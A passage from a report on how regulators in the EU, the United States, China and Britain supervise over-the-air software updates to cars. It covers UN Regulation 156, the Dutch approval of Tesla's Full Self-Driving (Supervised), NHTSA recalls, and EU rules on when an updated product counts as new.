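However, both paragraphs only require the maker to "assess, identify and record" the change. For each update, the maker must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those systems have type approval, and whether it asked an authority to approve the update. It must also list the target vehicles and confirm that the update passed its tests. These records would contain most of what an owner might want to know, but the regulation gives only authorities and their testing bodies access to them.

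A maker that decides an update affects no approval need not notify the authority. The Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the regulation's official Spanish text, requires the authority to check such decisions periodically but allows it to check only a sample. For these updates, European supervision works rather like American self-certification. This is reasonable for an update that rearranges the radio menu, but it works less well if the maker underestimates a change, because drivers may use the new function for months before the authority looks at it.

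Even a thorough audit would miss some changes that expand what a car can do. Regulation 156 defines software as part of an electronic control system, so a change to an AI model on the maker's servers seems to fall outside it. The regulation also does little to control functions that no vehicle regulation covers. If an update let a car order and pay for its own repairs, the maker would have to record the new function but might not need anyone's approval.

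### A steering update from start to finish

An identifier called the RXSWIN ties a car's software to its approvals. The X stands for a regulation number, so steering software, which comes under Regulation 79, has an R79SWIN. UL, a company that certifies products, says the rest of the identifier is the maker's own number for a particular version of that software.

Suppose a car has R79SWIN 0023, and its approved steering system can keep it in its lane. The maker develops an update that also lets the car change lanes when the driver taps the indicator. Under paragraph 7.1.1.9, the maker has to record this as a new function. The authority's earlier steering tests didn't include lane changes, so they don't cover the updated car, and the maker applies to extend the approval.

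The authority can decide from the existing evidence that the modified design still complies, or ask for a further test report. For a new lane-change function, it would almost certainly want new tests. If the car passes, the authority extends the approval and the maker changes the identifier to R79SWIN 0024. The maker keeps a register of all the software covered by the old and new identifiers, including hashes or similar data for detecting alterations.

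The maker then checks that the update is compatible with the last known configuration of each target car. The car must have enough power to finish the installation, and must be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state if the installation fails. Afterwards, an inspector can plug a reader into the car's diagnostic port, see the number 0024 and look up which software the car should have.

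If the maker had only corrected a fault and the approval needed no extension, the identifier would have stayed at 0023 even though the software had changed. An unchanged RXSWIN therefore means the approval is the same, but the car may still behave differently.

### What the owner learns

Under paragraph 7.2.2.2 of Regulation 156, the maker must show that the "vehicle user is able to be informed" about an update before installation, but the regulation doesn't require the owner's consent. The information must include the update's purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions, so a message that mentioned only "improvements" would not be enough. After installation, the user must be able to find out what changed in the vehicle and whether the manual has changed.

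But under paragraph 2.6, the "vehicle user" may be the driver or owner, an authorised technician, or an employee of a fleet manager or of the vehicle's maker. On a literal reading, a maker could comply by making the information available to its own staff, and the owner might learn nothing. The definition is probably this broad because technicians install some updates in workshops and makers update cars they haven't sold yet. Even so, the rule could easily have required notice to the owner or driver whenever there is one.

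Authorities have some room to ask for more. In its application for approval, the maker must explain how it can inform the user before and after an update, so an authority can see whether the method leaves out the owner. An official interpretation document for paragraph 7 covers what makers may use as evidence that they comply, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 156* (2021).

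A maker that follows paragraph 7.2.2.2 in the ordinary way tells owners about an update in advance but gives them no choice about it. Where European authorities have wanted drivers to understand more, they have relied mainly on their power to approve or refuse the function. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport and communications agency, wanted users to receive further information on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) before any approval in Finland. An authority has much more leverage when it can withhold approval than when it can only check that users could be informed.

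### Changes to the rules, and cars already on the road

The original text of Regulation 156 is still the safest guide to what makers must do. In 2025 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations was considering a revised version (the 01 series of amendments). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records a September 2025 proposal that each certificate state which version it follows, because makers may have to change their management systems to meet the revised one.

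That month, the international associations of carmakers and European parts suppliers also submitted questions and answers on RXSWINs. GlobalAutoRegs lists these alongside proposals to amend the 01 series. In March 2026 NTSEL, a Japanese testing laboratory, was still asking what the 01 series required for RXSWINs, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*. These papers show that makers and authorities were preparing for the revision, but they don't show that it had taken effect.

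An RXSWIN is useful only if the regulation for the updated function uses it. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, asked regulators to add the identifier to the relevant regulations. At a meeting in April 2026, UN experts were still discussing how to apply it to them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). France submitted amendments to 15 regulations for that meeting, including those on steering and driver assistance, probably for this purpose.

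Zastrow also pointed out that type approval covers a design, while national registration law applies to cars already on the road. An authority may therefore approve an update for a vehicle type without settling whether owners of registered cars can use it. He wanted governments to harmonise their laws so that makers could send such updates to registered vehicles.

In June 2026, Traficom decided that cars already in use don't usually need a modification inspection when they get Full Self-Driving, because the Dutch authority had already assessed the car with the system installed. It was still considering cars whose owners had made changes that needed an inspection, such as unusual tyres or lowered suspension. It also looked at how the approval took wear into account, and noted that Tesla's maintenance programme includes no regular condition inspections. This matters because an update may reach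 cars that have been driven hard for years, while an authority tests a car in good order.

### The Dutch approval of Full Self-Driving

The most important test of these rules so far is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved on 10 April 2026. Tesla had tried to hurry the decision. After Tesla posted on X in November 2025, RDW confirmed that the company was due to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, but said it was not yet certain the schedule would hold.

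RDW approved the system under Regulation 171, which covers systems that help with driving while the driver remains responsible. According to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026), the regulation requires measures against overreliance, including visual, audible and haptic warnings. European authorities had already approved hands-off driving on motorways for BMW and Ford, but Tesla wanted approval for other roads too, including city streets.

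Regulation 171 did not allow everything Tesla wanted, so the company used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Under Article 39, an authority can approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the maker shows that it is at least as safe and as good for the environment. In Tesla's *Article 39*, the company asked for five exemptions:

1. On highways, the car may begin manoeuvres such as lane changes itself, without asking for hands on the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually.
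2. The car may do the same on other roads.
3. The car may begin a manoeuvre even if it has detected that the driver is inattentive or is already warning the driver.
4. The car may exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration.
5. In certain cases, the car may exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to match the surrounding traffic.

The third of these is the hardest to reconcile with a system that depends on supervision. Tesla argues that inattention before a lane change is rare. In North America, its monitoring system had warned the driver in the seven seconds before a lane change in only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. That is still almost 13 million lane changes, and these are the ones for which the exemption matters. Tesla also collected the figures with its North American monitoring system rather than its European one.

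The fifth has a similar problem. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the car exceeded the detected speed limit, and found that the car almost never drove faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. This is good evidence that the car keeps pace with traffic, but the traffic may also be speeding.

### How good was the evidence?

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe. It compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that didn't have it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

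RDW published this account after a dispute in June. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Tesla had given RDW self-published safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading marketing. The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, explained the approval to parliament on 16 June. RDW supported him and denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

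The disagreement may be partly about which data mattered. Tesla's most impressive figures come from North America, where it reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the system on, depending on the type of road, than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers turn the system on mainly when driving is easy, its record will look better than it should. RDW itself warned in April that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable.

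The European data avoid that problem but have others. Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. The true rate of such collisions could still be as high as one every 265,000 miles, at the 95% confidence level. The drivers were testing the system for Tesla and were probably more careful than ordinary customers. This difference matters a great deal because Traficom describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's "primary means of risk management".

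Before the release, there was a lot of data on ordinary drivers using the American software but much less on the European software, and most of that came from test drivers. RDW's tests fill part of the gap because they show how the European system behaves in difficult conditions, but they can't show whether thousands of customers will still be watching the road after a year of uneventful driving. The full assessment is confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how RDW weighed this limitation.

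RDW's public claims also became more cautious. In April it described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June as "at least as safe", which is all Article 39 requires. Both times, RDW's reason was that the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. It didn't explain why it had changed the wording.

### Release and supervision

Tesla included driver education materials in its safety case, which suggests that the compulsory tutorial and quiz for Dutch drivers were part of the function's approval and had little to do with the notice rules in Regulation 156. By June, about ten weeks after the approval, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had the system.

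RDW changed Tesla's mandatory reports from yearly to monthly. It can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla if the data are worrying. By June, the cars had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", a term RDW didn't define. On 1 December, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that no incident had yet required RDW to intervene.

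This is reassuring about common faults, but not about rare, deadly ones. If ordinary driving led to one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, a system that was only as safe would still have an 89% chance of covering 24 million kilometres without one.

RDW will also have to decide how far its approval of version 2026.3.6 covers later versions. The day before RDW announced that approval, Elon Musk promised a version 15 whose AI model would have ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, according to The Next Web (2026). Full Self-Driving relies on a neural network that learns to drive from examples, so a new model can change how the car behaves at every junction without changing its top speed or any other limit in the approval file.

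The requirement in paragraph 7.1.1.9 to consider whether old test results still apply is the best protection here, because RDW's tests of the current model could hardly cover one ten times larger. But Tesla might retrain the current model every few weeks, and each change could be small enough to pass as routine. Under Regulation 156, the maker first decides whether the approval needs an extension. It would help if RDW repeated a fixed set of its own tests on each new or retrained model, whatever Tesla decided.

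### The other EU countries

The Dutch approval is a provisional EU type approval, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter from the minister to parliament. It was at first valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states may recognise it. For it to apply across the EU, their representatives have to vote for it in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles.

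Shahan (2026) reports in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium* that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed the Netherlands by mid-June, although Tesla still had tests to pass in Belgium. Finland's regulator, Traficom, was more hesitant. It viewed the system positively overall and accepted that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but wanted to be sure that a driver could take over in time if the car made a sudden mistake. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to grip it first, possibly while the car is turning it. Traficom was also looking at how the system overtakes on winding two-way roads, where its cameras may not see far enough ahead.

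Several countries objected to the speed offset, a setting that let the car exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, or drive at up to 75 km/h where the limit is 50. Tesla argued that drivers need some flexibility because the system sometimes misreads the limit and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the setting also lets drivers speed deliberately.

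In October Germany's transport minister backed fast approval across the EU, and Tesla offered to rename the system (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Germany's support depended on the new name and a 10% cap on the offset, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Tesla requested both changes, and RDW approved them on 3 November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). According to RDW, the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver. The offset also returns to zero each time the car starts.

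Tesla is sending these changes over the air, and RDW concluded that they did not require amending the approval document. Ten years earlier, Tesla had capped Autosteer's speed on some roads after owners misused it. This time it accepted a lower limit because it needed the other countries' votes, so their right to refuse restrained the function more than the update rules did.

By early November, ten member states had approved the system. Italy's endorsement later that month brought the number of supporters to 12 out of 27, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) gives the threshold as 55% of member states, or 15. Under the EU's usual voting rule, those states must also contain at least 65% of the EU's population, so support from Germany and Italy counts for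 much more than support from Estonia and Latvia.

*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, criticised the prospect of an unelected committee approving hands-off driving in cities behind closed doors, based on one country's approval. The criticism has some merit, though national recognition has at least given other authorities time to raise objections and win changes. If the committee votes in favour, the Commission must adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Other makers can then use the technology too.

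The vote has slipped from October, and may take place on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

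## How do the United States, China and Britain supervise updates to cars on the road?

The Dutch authority reviewed Full Self-Driving for eighteen months before Tesla could release it to drivers in the Netherlands. In the United States, federal law did not require Tesla to get approval before it sent the first test version to a limited group of customers in October 2020.

### Why an American maker doesn't have to ask

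NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Under self-certification, the maker declares that each new vehicle meets them and can then sell it. No standard specifies how well a driver-assistance system must steer or how closely it must watch the driver, so a car usually still meets the standards after an update that adds automatic lane changes. The main limit on updates is that a maker may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard requires.

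Tesla itself certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with the car in Austin, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car. A European authority would have decided whether those standards applied before the car carried passengers.

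NHTSA's power over driving functions comes mainly from the law on defects. If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the maker must recall it, even if the vehicle meets every standard. In a recall, the maker reports the defect to NHTSA, notifies owners and provides a free remedy. When the defect is in software, the remedy is often another over-the-air update, so the car doesn't have to go to a workshop.

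### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function that the company added through one update and removed through another. The October 2020 test version, called FSD Beta, let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph without first stopping. It could do this only if the owner's settings allowed it, the car was already moving below that speed, visibility was good enough, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

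Tesla had programmed cars to break a traffic law, although it had chosen the conditions with some care and many human drivers do the same at an empty junction. An owner could agree to this in the settings, but not on behalf of everybody else at the junction.

Tesla met NHTSA about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided to disable it on 20 January. Tesla described the decision as voluntary, though the timing suggests that the meetings strongly influenced it. In Claims Journal (2022), NHTSA said that it "maintains regular discussions with all manufacturers" about possible safety concerns with such systems. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla planned to start sending the new software in early February. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

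Tesla had never installed the function at the factory, so updates alone had created the defect. The function had been in use for 15 months by the time of the recall, while the number of cars with FSD Beta grew. The official letters to owners were due on 28 March, about seven weeks after the remedy, so many owners probably lost the function before receiving the explanation required by NHTSA's process.

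### The 2023 recalls

In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta, partly because the system could drive straight from a turn-only lane. The remedy was again an update.

The second recall that year concerned driver misuse of Autopilot as well as the system itself. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021 and had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It began a series of meetings with Tesla on 16 October 2023, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had built with Autopilot for the American market, and conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

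When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it found that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that worked in so many places, and that this mismatch had produced a "critical safety gap" (Carrier Management, 2024). This brought NHTSA close to the NTSB's view of the Williston crash.

The remedy spread quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars had it by the end of 2025, almost 99% of those recalled. Recalls that need a visit to a dealer seldom reach that share. But the figure counts installations and doesn't measure whether the update solved the problem.

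### Did the December remedy work?

On the day NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it opened another into whether the recall remedy worked. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse that part.

An opt-in protects owners from functions they don't want, but it is a poor way to deliver a safety repair because the drivers who most need stricter checks are the least likely to turn them on.

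Twenty crashes among two million cars in a few months are weak evidence that the recall failed, since even an excellent remedy would not prevent every crash. NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency could find no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began if the cabin camera was covered. The recall apparently added no supervision for drivers who blocked the camera.

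NHTSA also asked why Tesla had sent other updates that seemed to address the same concerns without making them part of the recall. The difference matters to outsiders because a recall produces a public description of the defect, a letter to each owner and quarterly figures on repairs, while an ordinary update may produce only a line in the release notes. *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' software under investigation for traffic safety violations* (O'Kane, 2025) reported that the inquiry was still open in October 2025, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed it since.

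NHTSA doesn't always insist on a recall. In early 2025 it opened an inquiry into Actually Smart Summon, a later version of the function that lets a car drive itself across a car park to its owner. It had reports of about 100 crashes, mostly at low speed into parked cars, garage doors and gates, but no reports of injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla sent six updates to improve the function, and NHTSA ended the inquiry in April 2026. The agency said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists, according to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). This seems a sensible use of a small agency's time, but it lets a maker release a function, learn from a hundred minor collisions and repair it without declaring a defect.

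### Two open investigations of Full Self-Driving

The more advanced of the two investigations began in October 2024 and concerns driving in glare, fog and dust. In 2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and sent existing cars an update meant to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this system may have failed to detect poor visibility or to warn the driver in time. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of these crashes.

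Tesla said publicly that it had a new way of processing camera images that removed the problem of glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) acknowledges that, 17 months into its investigation, the agency did not know when Tesla had sent this update out or which cars had it. A European authority could have used the records that UN Regulation 156 requires to look up which cars the update was meant for.

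On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last investigative step before a decision. In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For each update related to the suspected defect, Tesla must describe the update's effect on safety and say whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. The same request covers changes that Tesla may send to cars within the next 120 days.

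This is about as close as the American system comes to advance notice of an update, and NHTSA obtained it only by opening an investigation into one suspected defect. The agency can fine Tesla up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer, to a maximum of about $139 million, which is a serious sum for most companies but less so for one of Tesla's size.

Some of the requests concern the driver's understanding. NHTSA asked why Tesla had changed a warning of degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also listed 15 public statements about the system, including Musk's reply about texting, and asked whether each was accurate. NHTSA also requested monthly mileage for each driving mode since July 2024. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that makers report such figures routinely. Makers now have to report certain crashes under a standing order from NHTSA, but nobody can calculate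 a crash rate without the mileage.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but it got an extension to 23 September for several of them, including the list of updates, because it needed more time to identify all the updates (NHTSA, 2026). If the maker needs three months to list the relevant changes to its own system, an owner is unlikely to be able to keep track of them.

NHTSA opened the other investigation on 7 October 2025 to examine whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws. It covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car drove into a junction against a red light. Other cars turned into oncoming lanes. Some went straight on from turn-only lanes, one of the faults that Tesla's recall of February 2023 was supposed to correct.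 The reports don't show whether that remedy failed or a later software version brought the fault back.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, as you would expect when many cars run the same software. Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. A repeated fault is easier to find and fix than a human driver's lapse, but drivers at other junctions may encounter it before Tesla does.

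In this case, NHTSA is mainly asking whether the driver can supervise at all when the car does something unexpected. If a car stops correctly at a red light and then suddenly sets off, even an attentive driver may have too little time to react. The answer affects how much a carmaker can rely on driver supervision to justify new functions.

By December 2025, NHTSA had received 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to Ashraf's *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens*. These are allegations, and publicity about an investigation tends to bring in more. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to submit the last of its answers. The case still appears to be at the preliminary stage.

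### What California adds

Condon and Ott (2025) noted in *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes* that these inquiries could upset Musk's plan to make millions of existing Teslas driverless with an over-the-air update. No federal rule requires advance approval for that update, but some states require it, and California's system is the best known.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing automated vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A company applying for a permit describes the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as the types of road, places, speeds and weather. The company needs the DMV's approval before widening these conditions. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the state's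 utilities commission.

The rules can apply to privately owned cars as well as taxis. In June 2023 the DMV gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for Drive Pilot, which drives on certain highways in daylight at up to 40 mph while the driver does something else. To raise the limit to 60 mph with an update, Mercedes would need the DMV's approval again, even though the car, its owner and perhaps most of its code would be the same.

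The DMV can also suspend a permit, as it did with the taxi company Cruise in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. A suspension works much faster than a federal defect investigation.

California's permits leave two large gaps. They cover only automated driving, so Tesla doesn't need one to send Californians new versions of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as long as the driver has to supervise. They also share a weakness with the Dutch approval, because a new AI model can change how the car drives without changing the listed roads, speeds or weather.

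### China requires makers to file first

Since 2021, China's industry ministry has required carmakers to get approval before adding or updating automated driving functions remotely. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* describes a joint notice that the ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles recalls, issued on 25 February 2025 on connected vehicles with driver assistance and over-the-air updates. The two agencies published it three days later with immediate effect, according to TÜV Rheinland's *China*.

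Just Auto reports that makers must now submit technical details of both their driver-assistance systems and their updates when they apply to sell a vehicle. They must also file updates with the authorities. Filing is weaker than approval, because the maker doesn't necessarily need the authority's agreement before going ahead. APA Engineering, a supplier to the industry, says the notice goes further, requiring advance approval for critical updates and a recall for any patch that corrects a defect. Advance approval for critical updates fits the 2021 rule on automated driving, but it would be surprising if every important update needed a formal decision.

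A month after the notice, on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. Xiaomi said the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on until shortly before the impact. The crash probably explains why the ministry enforced the notice so energetically. On 16 April officials called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and a ministry centre to go through the filing requirements. They told the carmakers to test driver assistance fully, inform users properly and stop exaggerating what the systems could do, according to SMM.

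Like NHTSA, the Chinese market regulator treats some updates as recalls. In January 2025 Xiaomi recalled 30,931 SU7s with an over-the-air update because a software fault could impair parking assistance, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi EV recalls over 30,000 SU7 EVs via OTA update* (2025). That September it recalled about 117,000 more because the driver assistance might not recognise or respond to some hazards on highways.

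In August 2025 the two authorities also proposed tougher wording that would bar companies from sending out any update without filing it first (Ge (2025), *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*). The draft also covered how makers publicise their systems, and was open for comment until 15 September (LexisNexis China's *Two Departments to Enhance Regulation in Recall and Production Consistency* (2025)). In October the market regulator was planning a dedicated reporting system for updates, according to China Daily.

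China's main change in 2026 is a mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January. Like UN Regulation 156, it requires makers to have a management system for updates and to inform users about them. Makers have until 2028 to make older types comply, so the standard does not yet cover many cars already on Chinese roads.

Chinese authorities therefore learn about an update much earlier than NHTSA does. It is harder to judge from outside whether they use the information well. They could receive thousands of filings a year, and if they read few of them closely, they would have little more control than a regulator that waits for crashes.

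### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain, like the EU, still uses type approval, so a new driver-assistance function generally has to fit within an approval. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate decision for cars that drive themselves without anyone watching the road.

The Act applies to a vehicle "designed or adapted" to travel autonomously. The word "adapted" covers a car that becomes self-driving through an update years after its sale. To count as self-driving in law, the car must be able to drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it, and the transport secretary must authorise it. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the function may be used. It also names a company, usually the maker or software developer, that takes responsibility for how the car drives.

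Authorisation changes the driver's legal position. While an authorised function is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but must still take over when the car signals them to. If a maker sent out equally capable software without authorisation, the person in the seat would remain the driver and could be prosecuted for whatever the car did. This makes it risky for a maker to let customers believe that an update has made their cars self-driving, and the Act makes it an offence for a business to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it is self-driving.

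The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can fine the responsible company. So if an update made an authorised car perform worse, the owner could lose the legal right to stop watching the road, even though the software would still be in the car.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer may limit what it pays an insured owner who failed to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical. If the maker bundles such an update with a new driving function, the owner has to accept the function or risk a smaller payout.

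Most of the 2024 Act's scheme is not yet operating. In June 2025 the Department for Transport planned to open permits for driverless passenger services in spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no update can yet make a privately owned car legally self-driving in Britain.

### Who decides, and who can undo it

The table compares the four systems. The British row describes the Act as it will work once it is fully in force.

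| System | Who must act before release | Who is told | May the owner refuse? | Who can reverse the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, driver assistance | Only the maker | NHTSA and owners if there is a recall; otherwise the maker decides | Depends on the maker | The maker; NHTSA can order a recall |
| California, automated driving | The DMV must approve wider operating conditions | The DMV, and the utilities commission for passenger services | Depends on the maker | The maker; the DMV can suspend the permit |
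| China | The maker files the update; the industry ministry must approve automated driving | The authorities and users | Users must be informed, but a right to refuse is less clear | The maker; the market regulator can order a recall |
| Britain, self-driving cars | The transport secretary must authorise the vehicle | The transport secretary | Depends on the maker, and refusing a safety-critical update may reduce insurance cover | The maker; the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw authorisation |

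## When does the law treat an updated product as a new one?

Most devices other than cars go on sale without an authority's approval. In the European Union, before a product goes on sale, the maker carries out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the product meets the safety rules. Only certain riskier products need an outside testing body. If the maker later carries out a substantial modification, a change so large that EU law treats the result as a new product, it has to assess the product again.

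Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces this idea to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. Under the guide, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, it also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and the maker then supplies the changed product. The maker doesn't have to retest anything the change doesn't affect. It may treat a software update as maintenance if the update doesn't affect compliance.

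A maker that foresaw a change may therefore avoid a second assessment, and later laws have kept this exception in various forms. Suppose a company sells a household robot after assessing it for carrying things such as shopping and laundry. Two years later, it sends an update that lets the robot use the stove while nobody is home, which creates a risk of a house fire even though the hardware is the same.

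### The robot as a machine

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). Article 3(16) of the regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the maker did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the product's safety control system, or extra measures to keep the product stable or strong.

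The stove update creates a new hazard but may not meet the last condition. It does if the robot needs a heat sensor connected to its emergency stop. But the maker might argue that software limits, such as a maximum temperature, can control the danger and are not protective devices. The condition makes sense for a factory press, where a new danger usually means adding another guard, but it is a poor fit for a robot whose maker can add both the danger and the precautions in code.

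The regulation also excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and a domestic robot may count as one. The General Product Safety Regulation would then cover any safety risks that those rules miss. Its test for later changes is similar and also depends on whether the maker foresaw the change in its first risk assessment.

### Why the AI Act may not reach the robot

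The AI Act's test looks like a better fit. Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change that the provider, usually the maker, did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), the system then needs a new assessment, even if it stays with its current user. One example, in Recital 128 of the preamble, is a change of operating system that may affect compliance.

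Cooking is plainly a new purpose for a robot that its maker assessed for carrying things. But Article 43(4) covers only certain high-risk systems, and the robot is probably not one of them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act, including Article 43(4), does not apply. The Commission must instead add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale, but they need not reflect Article 43. The Machinery Regulation's narrower test would therefore still determine whether the stove update needs a new assessment.

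The AI in a robot that counts as a household appliance would probably not be high-risk either. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo an outside assessment, and under the amendment, an assessment required solely for reasons such as radio interference doesn't count.

For the systems that remain under Article 43(4), the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This spares makers from reassessing everything at once, but it also gives a company planning a large update a reason to release it before the rules start.

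Even where the test applies, its results are hard to predict. Schnurr describes a recruitment system whose vendor replaces the AI model with a newer version, significantly changing the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such a replacement. In another variant, the employer only lowers the score that candidates need for the shortlist, which may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same.

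A general-purpose assistant is harder to judge because it has normally not had a first assessment for a high-risk use. If its provider adds the ability to plan and operate other software, the assistant could start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Schnurr points out that the Act's rules on changes of purpose don't suit a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties, but these concern the model rather than individual devices in people's homes.

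### New functions as a security risk

The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, covers the robot whether it is a machine or an appliance. Under Article 3(30), a change is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed it. The definition doesn't mention foresight, but under the preamble, a software update that changes the product's purpose is not substantial if the maker foresaw the change in its first risk assessment. This exception doesn't cover an update that changes the hazard or increases the cybersecurity risk.

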